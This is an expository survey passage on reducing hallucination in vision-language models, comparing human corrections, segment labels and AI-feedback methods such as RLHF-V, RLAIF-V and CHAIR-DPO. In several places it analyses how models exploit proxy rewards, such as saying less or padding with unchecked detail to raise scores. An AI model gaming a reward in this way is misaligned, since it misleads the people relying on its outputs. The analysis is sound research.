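If the reference contains 5 of 20 facts, two false claims both go undetected with probability $\frac{15}{20}\times\frac{14}{19} = 0.55$. If it contains 10, the probability falls to 0.24. A better reference catches more errors, but the reward is highest for a caption that includes every true fact and no false ones, whichever reference is used. Lu and colleagues infer that a better reference speeds up training without changing what the model is trained to produce.

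Reference facts make wrong colours and numbers much easier to catch than invented objects, because the reference is likely to give the right colour or number. If it describes a plate of broccoli without mentioning cutlery, adding "and a fork" doesn't contradict it. The judge could still detect from the image that there is no fork, but it isn't instructed to check. The fork earns no credit for completeness, since only facts in the reference count towards that, so this reward encourages guessing less than one that rewards detail in general.

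However, the policy can't predict which facts the reference will contain, so the safest way to cover them is to mention everything. After a second round of training, with references written by the first trained model, the captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Factuality rose further, to 86.42, and recall to 60.92. Lu and colleagues report improvement on every measure, but precision on DecapBench fell from 87.80 to 86.42.

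People confirmed 494 false statements in these captions across 500 images, compared with 996 in GPT-5.4's much shorter captions and 442 in those of ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro. That is impressively few for such long captions, but it may be an undercount. The statements they checked came from comparing the five models' captions with one another, so a false detail that appeared only in the longest caption could easily have gone unchecked.

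The reward matched people's choice of the better of two captions in only 61.1% of cases. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choice, but they counted ties as agreement, which would raise the chance rate somewhat. A reward this inaccurate can still be useful in training if its errors are mostly random, but longer training would not remove systematic errors, such as missing objects that the reference doesn't mention.

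## Do human corrections of the exact errors work better than rankings?

Ranking two long answers doesn't record where either one goes wrong. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues instead had people rewrite the false passages of an answer, so each preference pair contains the error and its correction. In their own comparison, about 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination as much as 2,200 ranked pairs. However, the two datasets differed in more than the kind of label, and corrections to some models' answers have helped less when used to train other models.

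### How the corrections enter training

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) divides preference data into pairs made by ranking answers, as in LLaVA-RLHF, and pairs made by editing an answer, as in RLHF-V and POVID.

Yu and colleagues took 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction dataset and some that GPT-4 had written to request detailed descriptions. Muffin, a model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, answered them, and annotators changed only the false segments. In each preference pair, the corrected answer was the preferred one and the original was rejected. An annotator would delete "while sitting on a bench" from the caption with the invented bench, or replace a misread clock time with the correct one.

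Most of the text in each pair is identical, so there is little random variation in wording. But the text-only reward model succeeded on these pairs, which showed that shallow biases remain.

Plain DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token counts equally. Dense DPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced for RLHF-V, gives the corrected segments more weight:

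$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, which are the new text in the preferred answer and the false text in the rejected one. Yu and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 5. Dividing by $N$ stops the score from growing with the length of the answer. If an answer has 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, $N$ is $60 + 5 \times 4 = 80$, and the corrected tokens make up 20/80, or 25%, of the total weight. With equal weights, they would make up 4/64, or about 6%.

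Plain DPO already concentrates on the corrections more than that 6% suggests. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. The two texts are identical up to the first correction, so the policy gives each token before it the same probability in both, and those terms cancel. Unchanged tokens after a correction can still differ in probability, because the text before them differs. When a model writes two separate answers for a ranking, almost nothing cancels, and every difference in phrasing enters the loss along with the errors.

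### What changed in the model

Before this training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin without random cropping on VQAv2, a large collection of short questions about images with human answers. Training on the corrections then took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. The first six rows below are hallucination rates (lower is better), and the last two are LLaVA-Bench scores (higher is better).

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | GPT-4V |
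|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | 50.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench, object mentions that are false | 24.5% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a false object | 33.6% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a wrong position | 16.4% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a wrong number | 26.0% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| MHumanEval, answers with any hallucination | 74.7% | 55.5% | 45.9% |
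| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 | 102.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | 106.7 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate claimed in the RLHF-V abstract is the relative fall in the share of MHumanEval answers with a false object, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any hallucination fell by only 25.7% in relative terms, and more than half of RLHF-V's answers still had one. On Object HalBench, which covers only common objects, the relative fall was 75.8%.

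Of the 146 answers in MHumanEval, 49 contained false objects before training and 32 did after. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 11.7-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence is stronger for the drop in answers with any hallucination, from 109 to 81.

RLHF-V matches GPT-4V on false objects, but GPT-4V gives fewer answers that contain any error. Yu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4V's errors being concentrated in fewer answers. Three quarters of GPT-4V's hallucinations came from 45.6% of its hallucinated answers, while the same share of RLHF-V's came from 64.6%. GPT-4V also mentioned about twice as many objects per answer, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

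Yu and colleagues report that the model became more trustworthy without losing helpfulness. GPT-4's ratings of informativeness on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0, and the LLaVA-Bench score for conversation from 89.3 to 93.1. But the LLaVA-Bench scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell by 4.4 and 6.1 points. The lower score for detailed description could mean that the model leaves more out, but the paper does not report coverage.

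The results for typical objects in typical scenes should be read with similar caution. For ten objects common in living rooms, RLHF-V's hallucination rate rose from 5.5% across all images to 8.0% in living rooms, while GPT-4V's rose from 8.2% to 19.4%. Over four kinds of scene, the average increase was 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that the corrections taught the model to distinguish reasonable generalisation from overgeneralisation.

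Relative to its own average, though, RLHF-V was no more resistant to the scene's influence than LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over the four scenes, the rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6% for RLHF-V and from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5, an increase of a little over 40% in both cases. RLHF-V still invented these objects far less often in every scene. The test did not include Muffin, so it does not show how much the training changed these rates.

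### Which part of the training did the work

Yu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. All the figures are shares of MHumanEval answers.

| Training | False object | Wrong position | Wrong number | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
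| Corrections with dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

Tuning on VQAv2 alone, without preference training, produced half of the overall improvement (9.6 of 19.2 points). Most of that gain came from fewer wrong numbers, perhaps because VQAv2 has many counting questions. It did not reduce false objects, which decreased only after training on the corrections, so the corrections seem to be what reduced object hallucination.

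The extra weight in dense DPO made little difference. Plain DPO on the same pairs left 84 answers with a hallucination, compared with 81 for dense DPO, and the number with a false object was the same. Dense DPO did better on positions and slightly worse on numbers, but neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. One would expect such small differences if the edited pairs already direct most of the training signal to the errors. With random cropping, the overall hallucination rate was higher but false objects were slightly rarer, although Yu and colleagues blame cropping for some of them.

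A further experiment shows that a true answer is not enough if it goes far beyond what the model can see. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its share of answers with a false object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, which was higher than Muffin's share before any of this training. That fits Schulman's argument that example answers can teach a model to guess. Some errors in GPT-4V's descriptions may have taught the model a few hallucinations directly, but probably not enough to double the rate. Corrections are less likely to teach guessing than a stronger model's descriptions, because they mostly remove or repair claims the model had already made.

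### Corrections against ranked pairs

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with rankings by training their model on each. Training on 200 corrected answers gave about the same hallucination rate on MHumanEval as training on 2,200 hallucination-related pairs from the crowdworkers' comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF, and the rate kept falling as they added more corrections. They attribute this to clearer labels and feedback aimed at the false segments.

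Differences in which model generated the answers could explain part of the gap. The annotators corrected Muffin's own answers, whereas the ranked answers came from LLaVA-SFT+ and responded to different prompts. Lowering the probability of another model's mistakes does little for Muffin if it would rarely have made them. A fair test would have people rank pairs of Muffin's answers to the same 1,400 prompts, but Yu and colleagues did not run one.

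The number of pairs also doesn't show how much each method costs. A correction takes longer than a choice between two answers, but it can be worthwhile even if it costs much more. At the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues paid per comparison, 2,200 rankings cost $660. Two hundred corrections would cost the same at $3.30 each, which pays for about 20 minutes of work at $10 an hour, the rate Yu, Zhang and colleagues paid people to write image descriptions for RefoMB. Twenty minutes seems ample for correcting two or three errors in a 64-word answer. If the 11-to-1 ratio holds up, corrections were the cheaper way to improve Muffin.

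### Marking errors without correcting them

Annotators can also mark false passages without correcting them. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) collected such labels shortly before RLHF-V, in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions that the model InstructBLIP generated for 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators divided the descriptions into segments and labeled each segment as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with a fourth label for cases they could not judge. The analysis label covered subjective remarks, such as a closing sentence about the vibrancy of a busy street.

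Without a corrected version there is no preference pair, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss to work on single segments. For a segment $s$ that follows the text $c$ (the image, the prompt and the answer so far), the loss of their fine-grained DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} \;\;\,r & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid c)}$$

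They used a $\beta$ of 0.5. If training lowers the log-probability of an inaccurate segment by 3, the loss on that segment falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The lost probability moves to other text, but the label doesn't specify which text. When "while sitting on a bench" becomes less likely, the model may end the sentence or write "while sitting on a chair". Yu and colleagues criticise the method for this, arguing that a model cannot learn the boundary between right and wrong behaviour if it is never shown the right behaviour. The objection should matter more for a wrong colour or number than for an invented object, since the right correction for an invented object is usually to leave it out.

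In one experiment, such feedback worked less well when it treated analysis as errors. Gunjal and colleagues trained one version of InstructBLIP that ignored the analysis segments and another that treated them as errors. People then measured the share of inaccurate words in descriptions of 50 new images, leaving out analysis. When the models always chose the most probable next word, 29% of the original model's words were inaccurate, compared with 17% for the version that ignored analysis and 30% for the version that treated it as errors. With random sampling, the figures for the two trained versions were 25% and 42%, respectively.

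InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that penalising this sentence made the model keep writing after it had run out of true things to describe. A correction that deleted the sentence would have shown the model where to stop.

They also used the labels to train a reward model, which chose the best of 64 sampled descriptions. This lowered the share of inaccurate words to 13%, but generating 64 descriptions for every answer is too slow for normal use. Choosing from 16 descriptions, the same reward model lowered the share from 19.5% to 16.6% for LLaVA and from 52.4% to 29.3% for mPLUG-Owl. The reduction for mPLUG-Owl is 44%, though the abstract gives it as 57%.

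An earlier version of the reward model had only two classes and counted analysis as accurate. It penalised false sentences but scored analysis very highly, so selecting by its score favoured descriptions with more opinion and fewer checkable facts. A model can increase such a proxy reward by saying less about the image. Gunjal and colleagues switched to a version with a separate class for analysis, but they still noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic, and possibly less precise, after training.

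No experiment compares marking errors with correcting them on the same model. The human evaluations don't show which works better either, because Gunjal and colleagues measured the share of inaccurate words and Yu and colleagues measured the share of answers with an error. *HalLoc* (2025) criticizes the labels in M-HalDetect because the marked segments mix true and false words and do not record the type of error. The HalLoc dataset labels single tokens by type of error, which would let a developer train against invented objects separately from other errors.

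### Corrections for a different model

Human corrections target the mistakes of the model that wrote the answers, so they may help other models less. When Yu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA on the RLHF-V data, its hallucination rate fell by a relative 5.9%, compared with 25.7% for Muffin, although Muffin's figure includes the benefit of VQAv2 tuning.

*RLAIF-V*, from a largely overlapping group, tested the data on LLaVA-1.5 7B. All the trained versions used the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset.

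| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | none | 54.5% |
| Human correction | the uncorrected answer by another model | 28.5% |
| Human correction | LLaVA-1.5's own answer | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own answer | LLaVA-1.5's own answer, with more errors by an AI judge's count | 10.1% |

The human corrections nearly halved the rate, but pairs of the model's own answers reduced it much more, even though the preferred answers could still contain errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out that the released RLHF-V data include no answers from LLaVA-1.5. Muffin generated 38.7% of the answers, the original LLaVA 28.8%, and three other models the rest. The pairs in the third row match a human-edited answer from one model with an ordinary answer from another, so the two answers differ in style throughout and the advantage of a small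 edit is lost.

As further evidence, they compare the models' scores on MMHal-Bench's eight question types. LLaVA-1.5's scores had a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the original LLaVA's, so it seems to fail on different types of question than they do. Each type has only 12 questions, which makes the correlations unreliable. More importantly, none of the runs used human corrections of LLaVA-1.5's own answers. The results show that old corrections transfer poorly to a new model, but not whether corrections of the new model's own answers would match or beat the AI labels.

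In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for the weakness. A corrected answer may be off-policy, meaning that the model itself would almost never write it. As the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero, the KL penalty for giving that answer any fixed probability grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn strictly off-policy answers.

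This claim is too strong for real models, because they give every answer some probability and the penalty grows slowly. Suppose the reference model gives a corrected answer a probability of $e^{-50}$, and training raises it to 10% while scaling down all other answers equally. The KL divergence is then about 4.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.47, which a moderate reward could outweigh. Many of RLHF-V's corrections also change only a few words of the model's own answer.

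Yang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the limit argument. They had GPT-4V make minimal corrections to 4,800 answers by LLaVA-1.5 and combined these with reference answers from the RLAIF-V data. They trained one version of the model on the preferred answers with SFT, to make those answers on-policy, before applying DPO. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are at the response level, except for coverage.

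| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO without that SFT | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

DPO without the SFT step still removed a third of the hallucinated answers on AMBER, so the model could learn from the corrected answers without that step. Adding the SFT step roughly halved the hallucinations that remained, and the 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. On AMBER, training the model only to imitate the preferred answers worked almost as well as DPO, and coverage rose slightly instead of falling. Corrections may therefore help partly because they give the model a better answer to copy, which neither a ranking nor a marked error provides. A model made the corrections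 in this study, but the SFT step would work equally well with human corrections.

### Cost and later use

If people have to correct the answers of the model being trained, each new model requires paying for new corrections. Yu, Zhang and colleagues give this expense as a reason for moving to AI feedback. Published prices for corrections are hard to find. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates that manual annotation costs about 30 cents an entry, and that its automatic labels cost 0.7 cents plus some computing time. Sun and colleagues paid the same amount as the manual estimate for a choice between two answers, so the estimate probably understates the price of rewriting an answer.

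The larger human datasets that followed did not use the RLHF-V format. The 2025 survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* describes M-HalDetect's approach as still exploratory. The largest human-labelled dataset it lists is *MM-RLHF* (2025), with 120,000 examples. More than 50 annotators and 8 experts ranked and annotated answers from several strong models for it, but *MM-RLHF* acknowledges that the cost of human annotation makes it hard to scale.

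By 2026 corrections were still in use, but models were writing them. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, two models must agree that a claim is false before the system corrects it. Where people remain involved, they may only check the result. The 12 annotators for *DreamRealm* (2026) judged whether a proposed answer fitted an edited image and discarded uncertain cases. They checked 500 samples an hour at CNY 0.0568 (less than one US cent) each. This is far cheaper than rewriting, but a person who can only accept or reject an answer doesn't provide the correct one when it is wrong.

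People still mark exact errors for testing. The annotators for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) highlight the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make an answer correct. RLHF-V's annotators did much the same, but also rewrote the errors. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) uses a committee of models to find such passages and predict how likely three human annotators would be to agree on each. It separates invented content from miscounted or misdescribed content, so a similar detector could in principle supply the segment-level labels that M-HalDetect needed people to make.

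## Can AI feedback replace human judges?

AI feedback can already replace human labels for training models not to invent objects, at least in the small open models that researchers have tested. In RLAIF-V, the best-documented case, an open model labelled the answers used for training, and the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. Developers still need people to check the result. On a broader test, human annotators found some hallucination in 44.5% of the trained model's answers.

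The methods differ mainly in where the label comes from:

- a stronger model that rates whole answers (Silkie)
- an open model that checks single claims (RLAIF-V)
- the model being trained, sometimes with an image-text similarity score (CSR)
- an edit that makes one answer in the pair worse or better than the other (POVID, HA-DPO)
- a hallucination metric that a program computes (CHAIR-DPO)

### A stronger model as the judge

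Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, built the VLFeedback dataset from 80,000 instructions. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 12 answered each instruction, and GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. They compared the answers by their average ratings, which gave up to six preference pairs per instruction, then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs and called the resulting model Silkie.

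Averaging the scores lets helpfulness make up for false statements. Suppose one description of a kitchen gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first has the higher average, 4.33 to 4.00, although GPT-4V rated it less faithful.

Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating as well as its helpfulness rating, because the two sets of ratings had very similar distributions. GPT-4V also rated its own answers, giving them an average of 4.59 for faithfulness, compared with 3.63 for the next best model. Some of that lead was probably deserved, but the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4V may be biased towards its own tendencies, such as writing detailed answers.

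GPT-4V's ratings carry some information about truth. It rated LLaVA-RLHF 13B slightly more helpful than LLaVA-1.5 13B (3.49 against 3.47) but less faithful (3.40 against 3.63). Human annotators in the RLHF-V study also found more hallucinated answers from LLaVA-RLHF.

Three people compared the answers in 100 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average. They judged overall quality, so this figure does not measure how often GPT-4V notices an invented object. Some disagreements arose because GPT-4V had misread the image.

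Silkie hallucinated less than Qwen-VL-Chat on most tests in the *RLAIF-V* comparison. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a false object fell from 40.4% to 27.1%. On MHumanEval, where people mark every kind of error, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 61.0% to 54.1%, a difference of ten answers out of 146 that could be chance. On RefoMB, the overall win rate against GPT-4V rose from 17.7% to 21.2%, while the trustworthiness win rate fell from 40.9% to 38.9%. Both changes are small for a test of 99 instructions, but one would expect them from a reward that mixes truth with helpfulness.

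In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) make a rare comparison of AI and human labels on the same model. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4V and, separately, on the 10,000 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with GPT-4V's labels but rose to 58.3% with the human ones. The two runs were almost equal on AMBER, at 34.5% and 33.7%, and the human labels did better on MMHal-Bench, where 57% of answers contained a hallucination, against 65% with GPT-4V's. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the labeller. But neither set of whole-answer labels helped much, which suggests that the form of the judgement matters more than whether a person or a model makes it.

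### Checking one claim at a time

Judges miss more errors in long answers than in short ones, as the results on *Multimodal RewardBench* showed. RLAIF-V therefore never asks its labeller to judge a long answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. The model being trained writes several answers to the same image and prompt, with random sampling and fixed settings. The answers share a style, so most of the difference between them is in what they assert.
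2. A small language model splits each answer into claims that make sense on their own and leaves out opinions. "A plate of broccoli sits on a wooden table next to a fork" yields three claims, one each about the broccoli, the table and the fork.
3. The same language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a fork next to the plate?" A vision-language model, the labeller, looks at the image and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no". If "no" is more probable, the labeller has rejected the claim.
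4. The answer's score is $S = -n_{\text{rej}}$, where $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims.
5. Two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. A program keeps at most two random pairs per instruction. It then drops pairs with very short preferred answers until the average length difference is below one word.
6. After DPO on these pairs, the updated model answers another 4,000 instructions and the process repeats, for four rounds in all.

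LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 34 billion parameters, labelled the answers for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Labelling took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about $770 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and training took another six hours. The 16,000 instructions could yield up to 32,000 pairs, and having people compare them would cost up to $9,600 at the 30 cents per comparison that Sun and colleagues paid. People would also have had to label new answers in every round.

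Besides the fall on Object HalBench, the share of MHumanEval answers with any hallucination dropped from 67.1% (98 of 146) before training to 44.5% (65 of 146) after, a difference well outside the margin of error. The score on MMStar, a test of general ability, rose slightly, from 33.3 to 35.4.

The trained model also hallucinated less than its labeller, LLaVA-NeXT, which mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 12.6% of its Object HalBench descriptions. People found hallucinations in 53.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's MHumanEval answers. Answering a question about one object, such as a fork, is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake, so a labeller's feedback can train a model to avoid errors that the labeller itself makes.

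### How much the splitting helped

Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured label quality by asking people whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the rejected one. The results below come from runs with equal amounts of data.

| Labels for LLaVA-1.5 7B | Human agreement with the pairs | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one score for the whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
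| OmniLMM 12B, single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V ratings (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |

With claim splitting, the AI labels' agreement with human judges rose from 66.7% to 96.7%. Both figures overstate the labels' accuracy, because a tie, where people see no difference between the two answers, counts as agreement. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, labels assigned by coin toss would score $t + (1-t)/2$. With a third of the pairs tied, that is 66.7%, so the whole-answer labels may have been no better than chance. The hallucination rate of the model trained on them hardly changed from 54.5%, which supports this interpretation.

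The sample may also have been small, since the three percentages for open labellers match 29, 27 and 20 agreements out of 30. If the sample was 30 pairs, the best labels and GPT-4V's would differ by only a few pairs, though the gap between splitting and not splitting would still be large.

RLAIF-V's 17-point advantage over VLFeedback on Object HalBench can't come mainly from more accurate labels, because people agreed with over 90% of the labels in both datasets. But LLaVA-1.5 wrote both answers in each RLAIF-V pair, while VLFeedback's answers came from a pool of 12 models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B.

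### What the score permits

Counting rejected claims penalises a long answer more than a short one with the same error rate. Suppose the labeller catches every error. An answer with 8 claims and 2 errors scores −2, and an answer with 4 claims and 1 error scores −1. A quarter of the claims are false in both, but the shorter answer scores higher even though it contains three true claims and the longer one contains six. The score could therefore favour shorter answers in training, but this example doesn't show that it did.

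The length filter limits the problem but doesn't remove it. It balances the average number of words over the dataset, but the two answers in a pair can still contain different numbers of claims. An answer with 4 claims can be as long as one with 8 if it adds a remark about the cosy atmosphere, which the claim splitter ignores. InstructBLIP tends to end its descriptions with such remarks.

Scoring by the share of rejected claims would make the two answers equal. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tried this and got worse results than with the count. Human agreement with the pairs was 83.3%. The trained model hallucinated in 53.4% of MHumanEval answers, against 41.8% for the count in the same experiment, and in 27.1% of Object HalBench answers, against 13.3%. A model can also lower the share without removing any errors, by adding safe claims. But the comparison somewhat favours the count, because both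 tests record whether an answer contains any error, so a model that claims less will do better on them.

Coverage, the share of real objects that a model names, gives a better indication of what training did. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the RLAIF-V model and LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. RLAIF-V named a false object in 16.5% of its descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 in 40.4%, while coverage was 50.3% and 50.1%. On this test, RLAIF-V did not name fewer of the real objects. Ranking it against other methods would require comparing many models at equal coverage.

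### When the labeller is wrong

A labeller can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and the count makes the second kind of mistake surprisingly important. Let $q$ be the probability that the labeller rejects a false claim and $f$ the probability that it rejects a true one. A claim that is true with probability $p$ then changes the expected score by

$$-\big[(1-p)\,q + p\,f\big]$$

Under RLAIF-V, no claim can raise an answer's score, so the model gains nothing by guessing. In the earlier illustration, a mention was rewarded for adding detail, which could make guessing worthwhile. But RLAIF-V doesn't reward true statements either, so it encourages the model to say less.

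With invented values of $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, an answer with 12 true claims and 1 false one has an expected $0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$ rejections, while an answer with 2 true claims and 2 false ones has $1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8$. The second answer scores better on average, despite having twice as many errors and a sixth as many true claims. A more accurate labeller would reverse this, which is one reason labeller quality matters even when most labels are right. In the table above, replacing LLaVA-NeXT 34B with the smaller OmniLMM 12B raised the trained model's hallucination rate from 20.6% to 33.0%.

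Training doesn't penalise false claims that the labeller consistently accepts. If the labeller mistakes a dark stain for a cup, it will accept the cup in every answer and every round. As training removes the errors that the labeller can detect, those it can't detect make up a larger share of what remains. Its scores will then be almost perfect, and only an outside check can reveal that the cup isn't there.

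This problem should be worst when a model labels its own answers, since both steps use the same image encoder. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this case with OmniLMM 12B, which had no stronger model to learn from. Its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% on MHumanEval. Self-labelling can work because models sometimes invent an object in a long description but deny it is there when asked directly. Training transfers the better answer to the description, but it can't add information that the encoder never captured.

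A model trained with DPO also contains an implied reward, which is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used this reward to choose the best of several new answers. When summed over tokens, it favoured short answers. With 64 candidates from LLaVA-1.5 7B, the chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. When the sum was divided by the number of tokens, they were 3.9 words longer. Choosing among 16 candidates with the corrected score lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's MHumanEval rate further, to 29.5%. Its Object HalBench rate stayed at 4.5%, so the gains were in errors that the object count mostly misses.

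Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), a method from 2024, uses another form of self-labelling. The model scores its own candidate sentences by the probability it assigns them, and CSR adds an image-text similarity score from CLIP as a check. Without the CLIP score, a sentence that puts a woman on the phone on a bench could score highest because people on the phone often sit on benches, whether or not the image shows a bench.

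CLIP-DPO ranks answers using similarity scores alone. According to figures that Qiu and colleagues quote, it reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object from 36.4% to 16.6% in LLaVA-1.5 7B, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.8%. CLIP takes little compute to run, but it reduces the image and the text to one vector each, and a small object such as a fork may barely change either vector. It also limits the length of the text, so when Qiu and colleagues used it to score long answers, they had to cut off the end, where false objects are most likely to appear. LLaVA's own image encoder is also a CLIP model, so the labeller and the model may miss the same objects.

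Some evidence supports combining two imperfect signals. Qiu and colleagues compared how often CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the latter using its own probabilities, picked the preferred response in existing pairs. CLIP did better on captions, and LLaVA-1.5 did better on answers to questions.

### Making the error on purpose

If a program adds a false detail to a correct answer, nobody has to judge which of the two is better. POVID does this, and also distorts images to provoke errors. HA-DPO, from 2023, builds its pairs of better and worse answers by editing answers with GPT-4's help. BPO produced 180,000 pairs by having a language model insert errors and by collecting the answers that a vision-language model writes when it relies less on the image.

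The labels are correct only if the edits introduce real errors. If a language model adds "and a fork" to a description of a dinner without checking the photograph, the fork may really be there, and training will penalise a true statement. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some rejected answers in the BPO data are correct. The inserted errors may also be ones that the model being trained would never have made. Such errors can look so artificial that reward models could recognise POVID's rejected answers without an image.

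The published results are correspondingly weak. POVID did little to lower LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rates. HA-DPO lowered them more, to 39.9% on Object HalBench and 53.4% on MHumanEval, but hardly changed the rate on MMHal-Bench.

Training on BPO's pairs unexpectedly made descriptions more detailed. In the DPO results that Qiu and colleagues report, LLaVA-1.5 7B's coverage on AMBER rose from 51.0% to 58.4%, and the false share of its mentions fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. But the share of descriptions containing a false object barely fell, from 36.4% to 35.7%, because the model named more things. In the 13-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 33.9% to 45.7%. Whether this is progress depends on whether a user minds one wrong object in a longer list.

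The same training damaged other skills. Accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about everyday images, dropped from 62.0% to 45.3% for the smaller model. Qiu and colleagues attribute the damage to easy pairs, in which the inserted error is obvious and the model keeps strengthening a preference it has already learned. Their remedy, DA-DPO, gives these pairs less weight. It brought GQA accuracy back up to 59.8% and lowered the AMBER hallucination rate to 28.0%, with coverage at 57.4%.

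*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) trains a model with a 70-billion-parameter language component on pairs of correct and rejected answers that differ only slightly, to make the errors harder to spot. The pairs concentrate on cases where models are known to fail, including questions that wrongly assume an object is present. Xu reports better grounding, but the comparison with leading commercial models is qualitative, so it doesn't show how much the method would reduce hallucination rates.

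### Training on the test metric

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHAIR-DPO, which takes its preference labels from CHAIR itself. The model writes two answers, and an object detector lists the objects it finds in the image. A program then computes each answer's CHAIRi against that list and marks the answer with the lower value as preferred. Dropping pairs with equal values removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

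This gives the model a direct signal that is easy to obtain. Unlike CIDEr, CHAIRi always counts a bench that isn't in the image as an error. The detector is also separate from the model's image encoder, so it can catch objects that a self-labelling model would consistently get wrong.

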